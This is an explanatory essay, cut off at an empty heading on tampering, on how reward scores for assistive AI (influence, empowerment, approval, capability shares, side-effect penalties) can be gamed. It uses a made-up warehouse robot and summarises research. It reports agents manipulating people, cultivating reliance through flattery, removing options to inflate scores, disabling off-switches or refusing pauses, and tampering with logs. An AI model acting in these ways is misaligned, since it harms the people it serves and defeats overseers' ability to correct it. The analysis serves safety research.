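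The group total is also a proxy, and it can mislead. In some *Harvest* runs, the total rose because one agent never learned to pick apples, which left the others with less competition. Jaques and colleagues excluded those runs. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the apples, and training for influence still scored higher than ordinary training. When they trained agents directly on the group total in *Cleanup*, every solution that scored above 20 left at least one agent with nothing.

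In one *Cleanup* run, the influencing agent walked only when it was going after an apple. The others couldn't see the whole map, but they could tell from its movements whether apples had grown. Designers hope for this behaviour because the agent gained influence by being informative. In a simpler test, one agent was locked in a box and another could either let it out or eat apples. The second agent opened the box in 0% of runs after ordinary training and in 88% after training with the influence reward. But locking up a free agent would also change its behaviour, so the formula could reward that too.

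Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may gain influence in uncooperative ways, but they argue that messages are safer than actions. A listener trained only on task reward can ignore a message, so it will change its plans only if the message helps it. Consistent with this, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more reward across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. In *Cleanup*, the best setting used influence as the only reward for messages. The argument assumes that agents meet repeatedly, so that listeners can learn to ignore a liar, and that listeners notice when a message has misled them.

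### Scoring another agent's state, or its control

If the robot parks across an aisle, Ben may still try to walk down it. His choice of action hasn't changed, so the bonus for changing actions is zero, even though he ends up somewhere else. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) covers this case by scoring an agent's effect on another agent's next *state*. Its method, SCIC, varies the first agent's action and measures the mutual information between that action and the other agent's next state, given the current situation.

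The score is high in situations where the agent could make a difference, whichever action it then picks. A robot has a lot of influence over another when it is right in front of it and heading towards it, and almost none from the far end of the hall. SCIC rewards agents for finding high-scoring situations, and Du and colleagues report that it outperformed competing methods on several benchmarks. They define an agent with causal influence over another as one able to "take control of" it. This is harmless in their setting, because all the agents share one reward and none can be steered against its own interests, but Ben and the robot don't share a reward.

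Guckelsberger and colleagues designed a related score in 2018 for a video-game *opponent*. It measures how much information the opponent's actions carry into the player's future state. Jaques and colleagues report that the resulting characters mostly stayed close to the player. A robot could also raise its score with Ben by following him around and getting in his way.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) ask whose control an agent should maximise, rather than how much it affects others. An *egoistic* agent raises its own empowerment, and an *altruistic* one raises the empowerment of an agent that the designers name. Shah and colleagues calculate an agent's empowerment as the capacity of a noisy line. The agent signals to its own future state through what it does, and whatever the others do counts as interference. The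 calculation finds each agent's best way of signalling in turn, given the others' current choices, and repeats until no agent can gain by changing.

The first test used two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic cord. Each pendulum controls its own hinge and has the most control over its angle when it stands upright. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one stood up and held the weak one down through the cord. When they were about equally strong, both could stand. When one became altruistic, the other could stand even at strengths where it had failed alone.

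In a simulated flock of 125 agents, egoism stopped the usual drift towards a common heading, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where everyone served one leader, the leader's empowerment rose. The others gave up their own freedom of direction to raise it, lining up with each other while the leader flew against them.

### Why helping and steering score alike

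Mutual information is the same whether Ben follows the lamp because it helps him or because he is afraid of the robot, so the influence score is the same in both cases. Scoring his next position instead of his route makes no difference, because his route determines his position.

A dishonest lamp can even score higher than an honest one. Suppose routes 3 and 4 are better on only one trip in ten, and Ben can't tell which trip. An honest lamp shows amber a tenth of the time and scores the 0.47 bits worked out above. A lamp that shows amber half the time scores a full bit for as long as Ben obeys it, but it sends him the wrong way on at least four trips in ten. Jaques and colleagues would answer that Ben soon stops obeying, which is a good answer if he can check the aisles himself and has no reason to fear the robot.

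Maximising Ben's own empowerment does better on this test, because a robot that scares him off his routes reduces his control over where he goes. But over short horizons, the robot would repeat the hovering copilot's mistake by trying to keep Ben at the central junction, where he can take any of four routes, and away from the loading dock, where he has nowhere to go while he unloads.

### Helping one person at another's expense

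An influence score that rewards an AI for raising one person's control ignores the effect on everyone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens to the person left out. (An earlier version was titled *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*.) Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they reach it. Training rewards the assistant only for helping the user.

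After training the assistant, Yang and colleagues estimated how much information the bystander's moves carried about its position three steps later. The assistant has *disempowered* the bystander if this quantity, totalled over the episode, is lower than it is when the assistant acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind in two ways. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

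| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More ability didn't always lead to more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it less often chooses one that hurts the bystander. The 96% probably arises because an assistant that pursues the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which removes most of the reason to freeze it.

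In the recorded runs, assistants also did harm in other ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal until the episode ended. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. In a third layout, the bystander started shut in a corner, and the assistant never let it out because the user didn't need the corner.

This last case depends on the baseline. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so part of the measured loss is accidental help that the trained assistant didn't give. A comparison with no assistant might give lower rates. The grid is also tiny, which makes collisions likely, and the simulated people don't adapt when something keeps getting in their way. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real assistant would harm bystanders. They do show that the training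 objective matters, since the two objectives gave very different results for the more capable assistants.

Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for the harm, based on actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. The bystander ends up worse off if the number of additional such actions the trained assistant takes compared with the random one, multiplied by the smallest loss such an action causes, exceeds everything the bystander gains elsewhere. For example, if the trained assistant takes 20 more of these actions and each makes Ben lose at least 0.1 bits, the product is at least 2 bits, which outweighs total gains of 1.5 bits.

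The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts in which a person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. The ordinary assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and did not change significantly in the other 48%. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell. The drop was statistically significant, though Yang and colleagues don't give its size.

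The sum weights the two people equally, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much Ben's freedom of movement should count relative to Ana's tools. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is harder in a crowd. Because the score is still a sum of empowerment, giving either person a useless dial would raise it.

### Training on approval

Designers could instead base the score on the audience's approval. Ben could give the robot a thumbs-up after each trip, and a company whose system addresses the public could count votes or sales. People can withhold approval from an advisor that misleads them, but its earlier messages may have changed how readily they give it. Approval may therefore fail to distinguish helping people from steering them.

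Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. The advisor can only talk. In each round the person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The key assumption is that ε changes with use. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. The rule for the next round is:

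ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Reliance fades at rate δ and grows at rate η, with growth slowing as reliance nears 1. The advisor's choice of message sets η. A plain *answer* has an η of zero. A *cultivating* message flatters or builds dependence, which raises η but makes the message a little less useful.

The advisor's reward is the approval it gets each round, *q* + αε. The first term, *q*, is approval for the content of its message. The second, αε, is extra approval from reliance, since people who already defer to an advisor question its answers less and rate them higher. A cultivating message reduces *q* by *c* in the current round, but the reliance it builds raises approval in every later round.

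Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message adds αη to the next round's approval, and the addition then shrinks with δ. If γ is the discount on later rewards, the total gain is γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ)). This exceeds *c* when γ is above a threshold:

γ\* = *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

Oberman's main example sets α at 1, *c* at 0.1, η at 0.01 and δ at 0, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. An advisor with a γ of 0.95 is therefore patient enough to cultivate if the relationship never ends. It stops when the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, because beyond that point another cultivating message would lose more than it gained. With a γ of 0.99, it continues until the person follows its advice about 90% of the time.

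If the person's reliance instead returns to zero at the end of each session, the session's length can change the best policy even when the advisor and its reward stay the same. In a session of fifteen rounds, a cultivating message in the first round can raise the reward in the fourteen later rounds. At a γ of 0.95, the discounted gain is about 0.097, just less than the 0.1 of reward the message gives up, so the best policy never cultivates. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, so the best policy does cultivate.

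The exact threshold for γ has no practical meaning because it depends on the other parameters. It would fall from 0.909 to 0.5 if each cultivating message were ten times as effective. The useful lesson is that tests made of short sessions can miss behaviour that appears in long ones, even if the advisor and its reward stay the same.

### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman measures the person's loss by what they can guarantee themselves, whatever the advisor says. In his example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without the advisor, they always choose the hard one. The advisor recommends the easy one in both kinds of message, so the person can guarantee themselves only 1 − ε per round. The example has a single task state, so a score based only on states would show no change.

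By this measure, even a kind advisor reduces a person's control. If it always recommends what the person would have done, the results are as good as before, but the guarantee is still only 1 − ε. Oberman gives such an advisor credit in his overall index of loss but still counts the control as gone. Here he follows the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that depending on someone's goodwill is itself a loss of freedom. Readers who care only about results will find this odd.

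The model gives different verdicts on three common safeguards.

A check at deployment certifies that people rely very little on the advisor and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε. The second claim is true of every message by definition, so it rules nothing out. The first is true on the day of the check but becomes false later because the advisor raises ε. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the certified level, ignoring how far ahead the advisor plans, can rule out a nearly total loss.

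If a cap holds ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation, the lost guarantee is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)². When γ is 0.95, the most a person could gain is 20, and a cap of 2% limits the loss to 8. A cap of 5% or more gives no useful limit, because the formula then allows a loss of at least 20. A cap also doesn't remove the incentive if it leaves room for cultivation.

Caps also don't undo earlier steering. Suppose each round carries a 2% chance that Ben follows advice to let his forklift licence lapse, and that he can never renew it. After 100 rounds, there is an 87% chance that he has lost it, even though the cap held throughout. The damage stays within the bound when measured from the first day with later losses discounted, but that may not reassure Ben on day 100.

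Frequent resets, which wipe the advisor's memory and return reliance to its starting level, weaken the advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance, and remove it if sessions are short enough. But resets don't undo past steering or limit how far reliance can rise within a session, for instance when a user arrives trusting or rapport builds quickly. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad and a reset erases memory that may be useful.

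All these results depend on the model's assumptions:

- One number captures how much a person relies on advice, although real people may trust an advisor about routes and not about money.
- The person either follows the advice or ignores it. They never learn something from it and form a plan of their own, as a driver might who infers a traffic jam from a strange detour.
- Reliance raises approval at a constant rate. The model assumes this and doesn't derive it.
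- The advisor can recommend anything the person could have done anyway.
- The advisor finds the best policy for its reward.
- The person's wants and unaided skills stay the same. If skills fade with disuse, the person loses more, and neither caps nor resets prevent it.

The second assumption probably exaggerates the danger, and the last understates it. The third matters most, because the advisor has no reason to cultivate reliance unless reliance brings extra approval. Oberman trained no system, so the model shows that an approval reward *can* create this incentive, not that any deployed assistant acts on it. He links the incentive to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, and to research by Williams and colleagues (2025) on manipulation by models trained on user feedback.

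The lamp's designers would do best to base the reward on Ben's results, such as goods that reach the dock undamaged and on time, and to leave out both influence and approval. They can still calculate the influence score to find out whether he notices the lamp. They could also keep the lamp dark on a random half of his trips. This limits his reliance on it in a way the robot can't change, and shows whether he still finds good routes without help. The robot could still make Ben easier to direct by blocking the routes he would otherwise have taken.

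## How removing options can raise the score

Blocking a route is only one way to raise a score by taking something away. Many capability scores are fractions, which go up when the bottom number gets smaller. An influence score goes up when a person has nowhere else to go, and a score based on satisfied wants goes up when people want less. Researchers have designed better formulas, but none of them prevents all of this. (The warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

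### Closing the area where Ana does worst

Ana can do six of ten jobs, which gives her a score of 0.60. Five of the ten jobs, including all four that she can't do, are in one corner of the warehouse. The robot parks a loaded pallet across the entrance to that corner, and the scoring software drops those five jobs because nobody can start them. Ana can do all five remaining jobs, so her score rises to 1.00. The legitimate way to reach that score was to bring her the tools for the four jobs she couldn't do, which takes much longer.

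She can now do five jobs instead of six. On a logarithmic scale, that is a fall from log₂ 6 (2.58 bits) to log₂ 5 (2.32 bits).

The same thing can happen with any share. Suppose Ana can do *k* of *n* jobs, and the robot removes *m* jobs, of which she can do *d*. Her new score is (*k* − *d*)/(*n* − *m*), which is higher than *k*/*n* whenever *d*/*m* is less than *k*/*n*. Closing an area therefore raises the score if Ana does worse there than she does overall. A robot trained on the share is rewarded for closing the areas where she is weakest, which are also where she has most to learn.

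Dropping failures from a test has a similar effect. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, its estimate of the model's time horizon rose. METR didn't trust the higher estimate, but training will favour whatever raises the score, whether or not the score is reliable.

### Directing Ben by blocking his routes

The influence score is the mutual information between the robot's action and Ben's route. If Ben chooses freely among four routes and ignores the robot, the score is zero.

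Now suppose the robot picks one of two routes at random before each trip and blocks the other three. Ben takes the open route because he has to reach the dock. Someone who doesn't know what the robot did has 1 bit of uncertainty about his route, and someone who knows has none, so the influence score is 1 bit. If the robot picks at random from all four routes, the score is 2 bits, the highest possible with four.

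| What the robot does | Routes open on each trip | Entropy of Ben's routes | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all four open | 4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Leaves one of the four open, at random | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Leaves one of two open, at random | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always leaves the same one open | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A record of Ben's trips would look the same whether he chose among all four routes or the robot picked one of them for him, because either way he uses each route a quarter of the time.

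Permanent blocking is the harshest restriction in the table, but it scores zero, the same as complete freedom. Jaques and colleagues' formula weights each alternative action by its likelihood, and a robot that always blocks the same three routes has no likely alternatives. *Penalising* influence to protect Ben would therefore fail too, because a robot that fences off three routes on its first morning would incur almost no penalty.

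They could instead score the most influence the robot could have, whatever it usually does. But as long as the robot can block and unblock routes, that score is 2 bits in all four rows, whether the robot actually restricts Ben or is only able to.

A better test is to draw one of the four routes at random before each trip and ask Ben to take it. He always succeeds when all four are open, and one time in four in each of the blocked cases.

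### Teaching Ana to want less

The designers might score only the jobs that Ana asks for, to leave out jobs she doesn't care about. At first she asks for all ten and can do six. Whenever she asks for one of the other four, the robot brings the wrong tool or brings the right one an hour late. After a month she stops asking for those four. Her score rises from six out of ten to six out of six, although she can still do only the same six jobs.

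Isaiah Berlin discussed this problem in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". If people are free when they can do what they wish, a tyrant can free his subjects by conditioning them to give up their original wishes. Berlin therefore rejected this definition of freedom. He later described freedom as depending on how many doors are open to a person, whether or not they want to walk through them.

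Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences *adaptive* when they change because an option is out of reach and the person doesn't notice the process. He distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have. He also suggests a test. If someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity didn't produce their wish. If Ana stops asking for glass work while the glass tools lie on her bench, she has probably lost interest. But we can infer little about what she would like from her silence if the tools never came.

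The economist Amartya Sen described a related problem in measuring poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time often lower their desires to what seems possible, so a measure based on satisfied desires makes their situation look better than it is. Sen proposed looking instead at *capabilities*, meaning what people are able to do and be. This distinguishes a person who fasts from one who starves, even if they eat equally little, because the person who fasts could choose to eat.

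These arguments support counting Ana's options whether or not she currently wants them, but that also means counting options nobody will ever want, such as the thousand settings of the useless dial. Sen proposes counting what people have reason to value, which requires somebody to decide what that is.

### Deriving a power metric with no denominator

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) draws on Sen's approach to define a person's power as their ability to attain many possible goals. The robot never guesses which of these goals the person has.

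A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they want, such as every state in which the glass is packed. Ana's *goal-attainment capability*, *C*, is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if the process has ended without success. Otherwise, it is the expected value of *C* at the next step, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. *C* is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. If she has a 90% chance of packing the glass in two steps and the discount is 0.99, *C* is 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88.

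The probabilities come from a model of how Ana really behaves, including her mistakes and what she doesn't know. The locked cabinet that raised her POWER therefore adds almost nothing to this score unless she knows the combination.

The metric combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ (sum over goals of *C*^ζ)

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven requirements, or axioms:

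- **Neutrality, monotonicity and independence (I1 to I3).** The names of the goals don't matter. The score rises whenever one capability rises and the others stay the same. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then gives the form *F*(sum of *f*(*C*)), where *F* and *f* are increasing functions.
- **Unreachable goals (I4).** Adding a goal with a *C* of zero changes nothing. This makes *f*(0) zero and gives the same *F* and *f* for any number of goals.
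- **Reliability (I5).** Taking some capability from a less attainable goal and adding it to a more attainable one raises the score. This requires *f* to curve upwards.
- **Delay (I6).** Multiplying every capability by the same factor doesn't change how situations rank. Together with the earlier requirements, this makes *f* a power function, *C*^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.
- **Composition (I7).** If Ana acts in two unconnected settings, her scores in them add up. Her chance of attaining a pair of goals, one in each setting, is the product of the two chances, so the sum over all pairs is the product of the two separate sums. A logarithm turns that product into an addition.

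The axioms leave ζ open, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. With that value, free choice among six outcomes gives +2.58 bits, and six equally likely outcomes that Ana can't affect give log₂(6 × 1/36), or −2.58 bits. Full control and complete helplessness are then equally far from zero, but this symmetry isn't evidence about how much people value reliability.

Under this metric, the robot no longer has a reason to close the corner of the warehouse. Closing it lowers Ana's score from log₂(6 × 1² + 4 × 0²), or 2.58 bits, to 2.32 bits. The four jobs there that she couldn't do added nothing to her score, so removing them doesn't raise it, and removing the one she could do lowers it. A plain share violates the axiom about unreachable goals, because adding a job Ana can't do lowers her share.

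Teaching Ana to want less doesn't raise the score either, because the sum covers possible goals instead of actual ones. But Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise, in which the robot gradually learns what people want and weights each goal by its estimated probability. Teaching Ana to want less would then raise the score. If each of ten jobs has a weight of 0.1 and four are impossible for her, her weighted sum is 0.6. If she gives up on those four and their weight moves to the other six, the sum becomes 1.0, and her score rises by 0.74 bits even though she can't do anything new.

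### When the metric still rewards removal

Suppose Ana can always pack glass. Mending pallets and building crates need the same clamp, and she manages each half the time. Her capabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so her score is log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.58 bits. The robot then bolts the clamp to the pallet bench. Now she can always mend pallets but never build crates, so her capabilities are 1, 1 and 0, and her score rises to 1 bit.

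The score would rise even if she had managed each of the two jobs 70% of the time. It would start at log₂(1 + 0.49 + 0.49), or 0.99 bits, and reach 1 bit after the robot removed crate-building altogether, even though the sum of her three capabilities would fall from 2.4 to 2.

This is a deliberate consequence of the reliability axiom. Heitzig and Potham (2025) present an earlier version of the metric in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and argue that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. With an exponent of 2, the certain outcomes give 1 bit. The coin tosses give four possible outcomes, each with a chance of one half, so the total is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is 0 bits. The comparison is convincing because it is hard to plan around a coin toss, but it is less convincing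 as a reason to take crate-building away from Ana. Whether she is better off depends on how much she needs crates, which the neutrality axiom prevents the metric from taking into account.

The robot may also shorten a list of jobs that Ana could do. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses among *k* actions and sometimes picks one they didn't intend. The chance of picking the intended action is e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The score is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) actions. If β is 2, Ana picks the intended job 45% of the time from a list of ten and 60% of the time from a list of six. Her score is 1.02 bits with ten jobs and 1.09 bits with six, so the robot removes four jobs she could do.

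This doesn't contradict the axiom that a lost capability lowers the score, because that axiom assumes the other capabilities stay the same. Here the others rise when the menu gets shorter. Heitzig and Potham present the result as an advantage, since a robot that maximised empowerment would overwhelm people with options. That holds if the robot's estimate of β is right, but if the robot underestimates Ana and sets β at 1, the best menu has only two jobs on it, and she has little chance to show that she could handle more.

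Swapping options makes no difference to the score. If Ana loses glass-packing and gains label-printing, she still has six jobs and 2.58 bits.

Another weakness, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, is that a set of goals can be distorted when some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose the set treats packing glass with each of eight colours of tape as a separate goal. If the robot fetches seven new colours and closes off one real job, Ana's score rises from log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, to log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham's alternative is to make every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose the set. But each setting of the useless dial is then part of a different state, which makes the dial valuable again.

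### Sharing power between Ana and Ben

For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores into one:

*P* = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ*I*))

The parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people with little power. If ξ is 1 and every option is certain, each person adds 1 divided by their number of options to a sum, and a smaller sum is better. Ana's six jobs and Ben's four routes give 1/6 + 1/4, or 0.417, so *P* is 1.26 bits.

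Suppose the robot blocks two of Ben's routes to give Ana four more jobs. The sum is now 1/10 + 1/2, or 0.6, and *P* falls to 0.74 bits. Even a million jobs for Ana wouldn't justify the change, because Ben's term alone is 0.5. Rewarding an assistant for *P* is therefore better than rewarding it for one user's empowerment, which caused a lot of harm to bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

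Taking options away from the person who has more can also raise *P*. If a forklift gives Ana her sixth job but could instead give Ben a fifth route, moving it to Ben changes the sum to 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.4, and raises *P* to 1.32 bits. The robot therefore takes the forklift from Ana. She might object, though many people would accept the transfer as fair.

Heitzig and Potham list such redistribution among the incentives that may be less desirable. They name several others:

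- The robot may give people false beliefs about each other. This can happen where people would do better by cooperating but each expects the others not to.
- It may refuse to let people destroy it, or even pause it. In a simulation where the robot's help was worth 10 bits to a person and destruction was a real possibility, the robot left the pause button working only if the chance of being paused at each step was below about one in eleven.
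- It may gain more power than the people it helps. If it does research and shares all its findings, some of them may be useful only to the robot because people can't understand them.

Heitzig and Potham hesitate to call these effects undesirable, because the robot produces them only when they increase total human power as the metric measures it. That defence holds only if the metric is right, which Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt. They expect the metric to miss subtle aspects of power, so they recommend that the robot favour high-scoring actions without always taking the top-scoring one. They also ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach. So far the evidence consists of proofs and simulations for very small cases, and they leave tests with real people to later work.

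### Penalties for lost options

A different approach leaves the capability score as it is and subtracts a penalty when the robot's actions remove options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's reward as:

reward = task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is a state to compare the present with, and *d* measures how far the present falls short of it. This β is a weight that the designers choose, and it is unrelated to Ana's mistakes.

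An obvious choice for *d* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But that penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states:

*d* = average over states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *y*) measures how easily the robot can get from *x* to *y*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). In the simplest version, which ignores delay, it is 1 whenever the robot can be sure of reaching *y*. In an example with ten states, all reachable from the baseline, the penalty is 0.1 if the robot pushes a crate along a wall and can still reach nine of them, and 0.6 if it jams the crate into a corner and can reach only four.

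Unlike empowerment, relative reachability also detects swaps. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a dish of sushi and leaves a vase in its place. The number of reachable states may stay the same, but the states with the sushi can no longer be reached, and the new states don't offset that loss because the formula ignores gains.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces reachable states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often get a reward wrong and correct it later. A correction is no use if the robot has already smashed the equipment. They therefore give the robot a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

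penalty = sum over extra goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is the best return the robot could get on goal *i* after the action. The designers divide the penalty by the sum of the *Q* values for doing nothing, then multiply it by a weight, λ. Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and cutting up a pallet lowers one of them to 4. The penalty is then 6/30 × λ, or 0.2λ.

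The extra goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in a small test world. Their explanation is that very different goals depend on the same things, so protecting a few random goals tends to protect the one the designers intended.

AUP penalises an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, because a penalty on losses alone gives a robot no reason to accept shutdown. A robot that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which AUP counts as a gain. The full version of AUP got the best result in each of five small test worlds. Agents disabled the off-switch under a version that penalised only losses, and also under relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change can also get in the way of useful ones.

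### Choosing what to compare with

Most of the known problems come from the baseline.

| Baseline | The robot compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | It stops other people from changing anything |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had skipped its latest action | It has no reason to undo its own damage |

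Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems in simple grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat the sushi, which is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. With the inaction baseline, several versions saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

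The stepwise baseline has its own problems. Some actions, such as putting a vase on a conveyor belt, do their damage several steps later, so the robot must predict what would happen if it did nothing after acting. The baseline also gives an agent no incentive to undo its own effects, which it sometimes should. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove the penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline allowed desirable undoing while preventing the undesirable kind.

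Doing nothing isn't always safe either. A robot driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that when doing nothing is the baseline, the robot is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The penalty can also stop the robot from working at all. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

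This problem is worse in busy places such as a crowded warehouse floor, where every move the robot makes changes who meets whom for the rest of the day. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such settings a large penalty stops the agent from acting and a small one fails to prevent real damage, because the measure can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A robot that predicts consequences better will foresee more of these changes and have even more reason to stand still.

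Exact relative reachability is also limited in practice because it requires a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for a thousand states. Krakovna and colleagues say this isn't feasible beyond grid worlds and suggest using a sample of representative states. AUP needs only one set of values for each extra goal.

### Whose options the penalty protects

The most serious weakness for Ana and Ben is that these penalties measure only what the robot can still do. If the robot locks the tool room and keeps the key, Ana can't get in, but the penalty is close to zero. The robot can unlock the door at any time, so it can still reach every state it could reach before.

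*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding a bonus to the agent's reward when it finishes its task, based on how well other people could do from the state it leaves behind. The agent doesn't need to know exactly who these people are or what they want, only how likely each possibility is. The designers choose the bonus's weight, from zero to so high that the agent ignores its own task.

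The choice of formula matters. Suppose Ana's value is the number of jobs she can do, which starts at 6, and Ben's is the number of routes he can take, which starts at 4. The robot raises Ana's value to 9 and lowers Ben's to 2.

- The average rises from 5 to 5.5, so a bonus based on the average rewards the robot.
- A second version gives no credit for improving on the starting point. Ana counts as 6 and Ben as 2, so the average falls from 5 to 4.
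- A third version looks only at whoever is worst off, and falls from 4 to 2.

The version that gives no credit for improvements protects Ben, but it also gives the robot no reason to help Ana. It can still miss damage to one person if a gain to the same person offsets it. If the robot breaks Ana's glass bench and mends her pallet clamp, she still has six jobs. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may cause harm and do just enough good to balance it.

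A bonus at the end also does not reflect what happens during the task. A robot could carry the only drill around all day and put it back at closing time. To address this, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a share of the rewards that others are likely to receive at each step, so it loses reward by keeping the drill while somebody else needs it. This requires estimating what others want, which Heitzig and Potham try to avoid.

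### Fixing the list before training

Whichever score the designers choose, they can detect most of these problems with a fixed list and a separate record for each person.

1. **Fix the list of options before training.** It should include jobs that Ana can't do yet, and neither the robot nor the scoring software should be able to shorten it. Closing the corner then lowers her score from 6/10 to 5/10 instead of raising it to 5/5. If the warehouse really changes, for example because a new machine arrives, the designers can start a second list and report both scores.
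2. **Count duplicates once.** Two entries are duplicates if nobody would mind getting one instead of the other. Eight colours of tape are one way to pack glass, and a thousand settings of the dial are at most one option. Ana and Ben are better judges of this than the designers, because they know which differences matter in their work.
3. **Log absolute counts for each person.** The log should say how many options Ana and Ben each have, which ones they are, and how often each attempt succeeds. The names of the options reveal swaps, and the success rates reveal a robot that makes one job reliable by making another impossible. Separate counts reveal gains for Ana that come at Ben's expense.

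The counts should come from trials in which somebody picks an option at random and asks the person to use it, as in the experiment with Ben's routes. Observing Ben's normal trips isn't enough, because they can look the same whether he or the robot chooses them. The designers should also run some shifts with the robot switched off. If Ben loses a route on those shifts too, the cause may be something other than the robot, such as a delivery lorry.

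If Ana learns to want less, the log won't show it, because she can do six jobs both before and after. To detect the change, the designers also need to record what she asks for. If she stops asking for glass work, they should ask her why. She may be tired of glass, or she may have stopped asking because the tools never came.

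## Scoring what changed in the world instead of what is reported

The log of Ana's and Ben's options is only useful if the robot can't alter it. A robot trained on the log gains as much from writing a ten into it as from bringing Ana the tools for four more jobs, and writing is quicker. The defence is to compute the score from recorded changes in the warehouse, using equipment and software that the robot can't write to. (The warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

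### When tampering beats honest work

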